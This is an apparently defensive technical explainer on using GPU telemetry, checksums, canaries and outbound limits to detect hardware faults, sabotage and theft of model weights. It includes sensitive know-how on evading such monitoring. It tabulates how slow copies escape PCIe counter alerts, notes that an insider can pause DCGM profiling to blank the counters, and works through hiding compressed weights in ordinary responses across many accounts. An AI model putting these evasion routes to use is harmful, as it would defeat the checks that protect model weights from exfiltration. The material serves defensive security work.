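Even a code that clearly indicates a memory error does not identify its cause. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that had run on an H100 for almost 23 hours when the driver reported Xid 48. The job failed 11 seconds later, and the server took no new work for 19 hours. The researchers treat this as an ordinary hardware error, and the log contains no evidence against that. One double-bit flip caused by Rowhammer would produce the same code and the same failed job.

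NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* recommends keeping the full message, its time, the GPU model, the driver version and any other codes that appeared with it. Its rules for choosing a repair depend on which codes appear together and which must be absent. A security team needs the same details, along with a record of who was using the GPU. A single Xid 31 error means little, but a series of them from an account that has never run GPU programs before would be worth checking.

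The absence of Xid errors does not rule out misuse or an attack either. Mining, as in SANSAR, and training a model without permission do not require a fault. The triple flip on the A6000 corrupted data without triggering an uncorrectable error, so it would not have produced an Xid 48.

### Wrong results that ECC never reports

ECC protects stored data but does not check the GPU's arithmetic. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters that sometimes produced wrong results. The faults were in the circuits that do the calculations, and the GPUs stored the wrong answers correctly, so ECC did not detect the errors.

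These faults are easy to mistake for sabotage or a software bug. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model. The loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped at different points in at least six of them, while other runs went normally. A saboteur who occasionally altered the training data in GPU memory could produce a similar pattern, and so could a software bug, which engineers usually suspect first.

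Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs, because many failed only on particular calculations with particular data. About 40 percent of the faults appeared around a year after the GPUs went into service. A GPU can therefore be defective despite a clean test result and an empty error log, which makes it harder to conclude that an attack caused an unexplained error.

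Zheng and colleagues built a system that checks results instead of counters. It removes all randomness and gives two groups of GPUs the same data and starting point, so their outputs should match exactly. When the outputs differ, the system narrows the search to one GPU and repeats the calculation there. Comparing outputs slowed training by about 3 percent during the search. ByteDance has used the system to resolve 40 incidents.

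The same comparison could reveal memory corruption by an attacker, unless the attacker changed both copies in the same way. Repeating the calculation might help identify the cause, because a defective GPU may fail again after the attacker's program is gone. But some of ByteDance's GPUs failed on every repetition and others as rarely as once in 100 million, so a correct second result does not rule out a defective GPU.

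A company that serves a fixed model can use a simpler check, because the weights should not change between updates. It can compute a checksum of the weights just after loading them into GPU memory, then recompute it at intervals. Flipped bits that remain in the weights would change the checksum even if ECC had recorded them as corrected. The company could then reload the model before investigating the cause.

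## What copying model weights would look like in the counters

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals unchanged, so it causes no memory errors or Xid codes, and a checksum of the weights still matches. Traffic counters might help detect the theft, especially the count of bytes a GPU sends over PCIe. No published experiment appears to have detected weight theft from NVML or DCGM readings, so inferences from these counters rest on calculation rather than experimental evidence.

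In the closest test to copying model weights, Benda and colleagues repeatedly copied data from an L40S to main memory, and the traffic readings were implausibly low. An operator should therefore copy a file of known size off its own GPUs and check the counters before relying on them.

### Reading a file, loading a GPU and copying the weights out

A company stores a trained model as a checkpoint, a set of files containing its weights. To serve the model, a server reads the checkpoint from storage into main memory and sends the weights to its GPUs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CLOAKLM* that the weights then stay in GPU memory while the service runs. A thief can copy the weights from storage or from the GPUs, and the two methods look very different in telemetry.

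| Event | PCIe traffic | Other GPU readings |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the checkpoint file from storage | No change | No change |
| A server loads the weights into a GPU | Receive rises | Memory in use rises |
| A program copies the weights out of a GPU | Transmit rises | Memory in use need not change |

Copying a model file between storage and a CPU doesn't affect any GPU counter, because the file never passes through a GPU. This is true even if the same model is answering prompts at the time. This is probably the easier way to steal weights, because the files are already in a usable format. To detect it, a company needs storage access logs or canaries, which are markers in the files that trigger an alert when someone uses a file without permission. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* recommends canaries.

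Copying the weights out of a GPU leaves a trace, but not in the readings that most dashboards show first. In Benda and colleagues' copying test, GPU utilization was 0 percent and power was below the idle level, so an alert for high utilization or power would have missed the copying.

In some NVIDIA systems, such as the GH200, a chip-to-chip link connects the GPU to the CPU. A copy to main memory uses this link, so it shows up in the link's own DCGM byte counters (fields 1076 to 1079) rather than the PCIe counters. Two of these fields exclude packet headers, so they should match the size of the copied data more closely than the PCIe counters do.

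### How NVIDIA measures PCIe traffic

NVML has a function that returns PCIe traffic in kilobytes per second. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for its 2021 drivers, the function counts bytes over 20 milliseconds. It does not work inside virtual machines that share a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software, so customers on those machines cannot use it to check for copying.

DCGM's main PCIe fields, 1009 for data leaving the GPU and 1010 for data arriving, are averages since the last sample. DCGM also has running totals for each direction (fields 1091 and 1092). It still lists an older transmit field (200), but NVIDIA advises using 1009 instead.

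On newer GPUs, NVML's GPM interface offers a similar average. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* gives its unit as mebibytes (1,048,576 bytes) per second, so an investigator has to convert units before comparing it with DCGM's figure or a file size.

DCGM publishes blank values while profiling is paused, which could hide the copying of weights. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a pause by one client affects the whole host engine. An insider with access to the host engine could therefore pause the counters, copy the weights and resume profiling. A team that relies on these counters should investigate blank readings that do not match a planned profiling session.

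### Why memory traffic does not reveal a copy

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or 17.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. To copy the weights, a program has to read all 17.5 GB from each GPU's memory once. But each GPU also reads its share of the weights once for every forward pass, which typically produces one new token for each request in the batch.

If the server runs 20 forward passes a second, each GPU reads its weights 600 times in 30 seconds. A theft adds one more read, an increase of about 0.17 percent, which is much smaller than ordinary changes in demand. The extra read also can't be identified from the counter, which measures how busy the memory interface was and not which program used it.

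Even on an idle GPU, the copy would barely change the memory activity counter. The A100 in one of NVIDIA's examples can move 1,555 GB a second to and from its memory, so reading 17.5 GB would take about 11 milliseconds at full speed. Over 30 seconds, that is 0.04 percent of the available bandwidth. DCGM's command-line monitor prints memory activity as a fraction with three decimal places, so it would show the copy as 0.000.

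### A fast copy in the PCIe counters

PCIe is more promising because inference sends little data back to the server. Jain and colleagues measured PCIe traffic on L40S GPUs over a link with a capacity of 32 GB/s. Traffic peaked at 6 GB/s while the server loaded the weights and stayed well below the link's capacity once the model was running.

Suppose a thief copies the 70-billion-parameter model from all eight GPUs at once, at 50 GB/s per GPU. That speed is an assumption, equal to about 80 percent of the theoretical limit of a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link. The copy takes

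17.5 GB / 50 GB/s = 0.35 seconds

If a monitoring program takes one 20-millisecond NVML reading every 30 seconds, the chance that a reading includes any of the copy is

(0.35 + 0.02) / 30 = 1.2%

Reading the eight GPUs at unrelated moments, rather than all at the same moment, would raise the chance of catching at least one of them from 1.2 percent to about 9 percent.

A DCGM average over the same 30 seconds includes the whole copy, whenever it happens:

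17.5 GB / 30 seconds = 0.58 GB/s

If normal inference sends 1 MB/s per GPU, somewhat more than Benda and colleagues recorded in their small inference test, the copy raises the average to more than 580 times its usual level. The increase is the same on all eight GPUs, which might not be true of ordinary traffic. In about 1 percent of cases, the copy would span two intervals, and each would show part of the increase.

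This result depends on DCGM averaging over the full 30 seconds. If DCGM takes a sample every second but the database collects only the latest one every 30 seconds, the chance of recording the copy falls to (0.35 + 1) / 30, or 4.5 percent. The running total avoids this problem.

### Why a slow copy is harder to see

The table shows how the same 17.5 GB would appear if a thief copied it at less than full speed. The averages assume that a copy shorter than 30 seconds falls within a single interval.

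| Speed per GPU | Time to copy | Chance that a 20-millisecond reading includes it | Increase in the 30-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 0.35 seconds | 1.2% | 583 MB/s |
| 6 GB/s | 2.9 seconds | 10% | 583 MB/s |
| 1 GB/s | 17.5 seconds | 58% | 583 MB/s |
| 100 MB/s | 2.9 minutes | 100% | 100 MB/s |
| 10 MB/s | 29 minutes | 100% | 10 MB/s |
| 0.2 MB/s | 24 hours | 100% | 0.2 MB/s |

At low speeds, the copy raises every reading, but by too little to notice. An alert set at 50 MB/s would catch the first four copies and miss the last two. A threshold low enough to catch a rise of 0.2 MB/s would also trigger an alert whenever the service became slightly busier.

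The running total helps detect copies that take hours. At a normal rate of 1 MB/s, a GPU sends about 86 GB a day, so an extra 17.5 GB raises the daily total by 20 percent. Changes in the number of tokens the service produced should explain most ordinary changes in that total, so an operator could compare the two. If the thief spreads the copy over 30 days, the daily total rises by only 0.7 percent, and a small software update could have the same effect.

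### Legitimate transfers that look the same

Normal AI work produces many large bursts of outgoing traffic, so a burst alone is not proof of theft. Four kinds of normal transfer can involve as much data as copying the model.

| Transfer | Why it resembles a theft | Record that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a checkpoint during training | All the weights leave the GPUs, often with other training data | The training log, and a new file of the right size in approved storage |
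| Moving cached context to main memory | The volume can equal the size of the model | The inference server's cache log |
| Swapping one model for another | The old model's weights may move to main memory | The server's log of loading and unloading models |
| Updating weights in reinforcement learning | The training GPUs send out a complete new set of weights | The training log, with one transfer for each update |

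Cached context is the most irregular of these. An inference server stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. When GPU memory fills up, it can move some of these results to main memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token at two bytes per number. The cache for about 427,000 tokens, or roughly 107 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, is therefore as large as the model. A busy service could easily move that much data in a few minutes.

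Other GPU readings can help distinguish a model swap from theft. When a server moves one model out to make room for another, memory in use usually falls, then rises as the new weights arrive over PCIe. A thief's copy leaves the original in place, so it doesn't cause this drop. Some servers discard the old weights instead of copying them, since they already have the checkpoint, and those swaps produce no large burst of outgoing traffic.

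Monitoring reinforcement learning requires counting weight transfers as well as matching their times to the log. In a system like the one that trained ROME, the GPUs that generate responses regularly receive new weights from the GPUs that train the model. If the log lists 200 updates in a day and the counters show 201 transfers of the full model, someone should look for the extra one. The count will be harder to interpret if the system also saves checkpoints or retries failed transfers.

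An operator could combine these records in one rule that flags any transfer near the size of the model that has no matching entry in a job log. The log should be on a system that the job's users cannot edit. The operator would still need process and login records to find out who started the copy.

GPU traffic that matches the job log doesn't rule out theft either. An employee could let an approved training job save its checkpoint normally and then copy the file from storage.

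### Other routes to the weights in GPU memory

The calculation assumes that a program on the server copies the weights. Jain and colleagues consider three positions from which an outsider could reach them without taking over that server:

- **Another machine on the same infrastructure:** It could read GPU memory by using spare PCIe capacity. The data would leave the GPU over PCIe, so the transmit counter should rise, although Jain and colleagues did not test this.
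- **Another customer's GPU on the same NVLink network:** The data would cross NVLink, so an operator who watched only PCIe would miss it. Jain and colleagues tested attacks from the other two positions but not this one.
- **A device that someone attaches to the server:** It could record the weights as they cross PCIe on their way to the GPU. The recorder adds no traffic, so the counters would show only a normal model load.

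Stolen memory contents are useful only if the thief can put them back in order. Common inference software makes this easier by storing weights in large continuous blocks. In a test based on an earlier attack, Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. Their defense, CloakLM, scatters the weights across GPU memory and periodically rearranges them. With CloakLM on, they could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time.

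CloakLM can also fill spare PCIe capacity with harmless traffic to slow down a thief. That would make the PCIe counters much less useful, because a burst of 0.58 GB/s could go unnoticed among gigabytes of filler. An operator who wants to keep the counters useful could turn off the filler traffic, since the scattering works without it.

Jain and colleagues assume that the server running the model is secure. An intruder with administrator rights on that server could read the checkpoint or the weights directly, and could falsify the GPU readings as SANSAR's operators did.

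### Why outbound limits are a more direct check

A remote thief has to get the weights out of the data center, so a limit on outgoing network traffic applies whether they were copied from a file or from a GPU. The limit still works after an intruder has taken over the server if a separate firewall enforces it.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate how long such a theft would take. They assume that the intruder already has the weights but cannot carry them out on a drive. The company allows only as much outgoing traffic as its users need and inspects the contents, so the intruder hides pieces of the model in ordinary responses to many accounts. In simplified form,

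days needed = compressed model size / (output per account per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

Suppose, for illustration, that the intruder controls 10,000 accounts, each receives 1 MB a day, and a tenth of that can be hidden data. The intruder can then remove 1 GB a day, so the 140 GB model takes 140 days. If the company has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the intruder has about a 24 percent chance of finishing undetected.

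A thief could copy the weights much faster by compressing them first. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with entries from a small shared table, then briefly trained the restored model to recover lost accuracy. They report that models can shrink by a factor of 16 with little loss. The method is too slow to use when running a model, but a thief needs to do it only once. In the example, a 16-fold reduction cuts the theft to about nine days and raises the chance of success to 92 percent.

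The evidence for that factor comes mainly from a small model with 1.5 billion weights. Compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight lowered its score on a general knowledge test by only 1.6 percent. If the original used 16 bits per weight, this compression is closer to a 14-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of the restored model's abilities.

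Companies can also make it harder to hide data in responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could plausibly have produced a given response. On a model with 30 billion weights, this check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent. If the same limit applied to all output in the example, copying out the compressed model would take at least 175 days instead of nine.

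According to Rinberg, Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this purpose, and they work because weights are very large and text responses are small. The limits are harder to apply to services that produce video, or to training clusters that send checkpoints to other sites, because their normal traffic is much heavier. They also don't stop someone from physically removing a drive.

GPU counters could still give an early warning if the thief copies the weights out of GPU memory quickly and then sends them out slowly. In the nine-day example, an operator who investigated the PCIe burst within a day could block the transfer when about 11 percent of the compressed model had been sent. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one.
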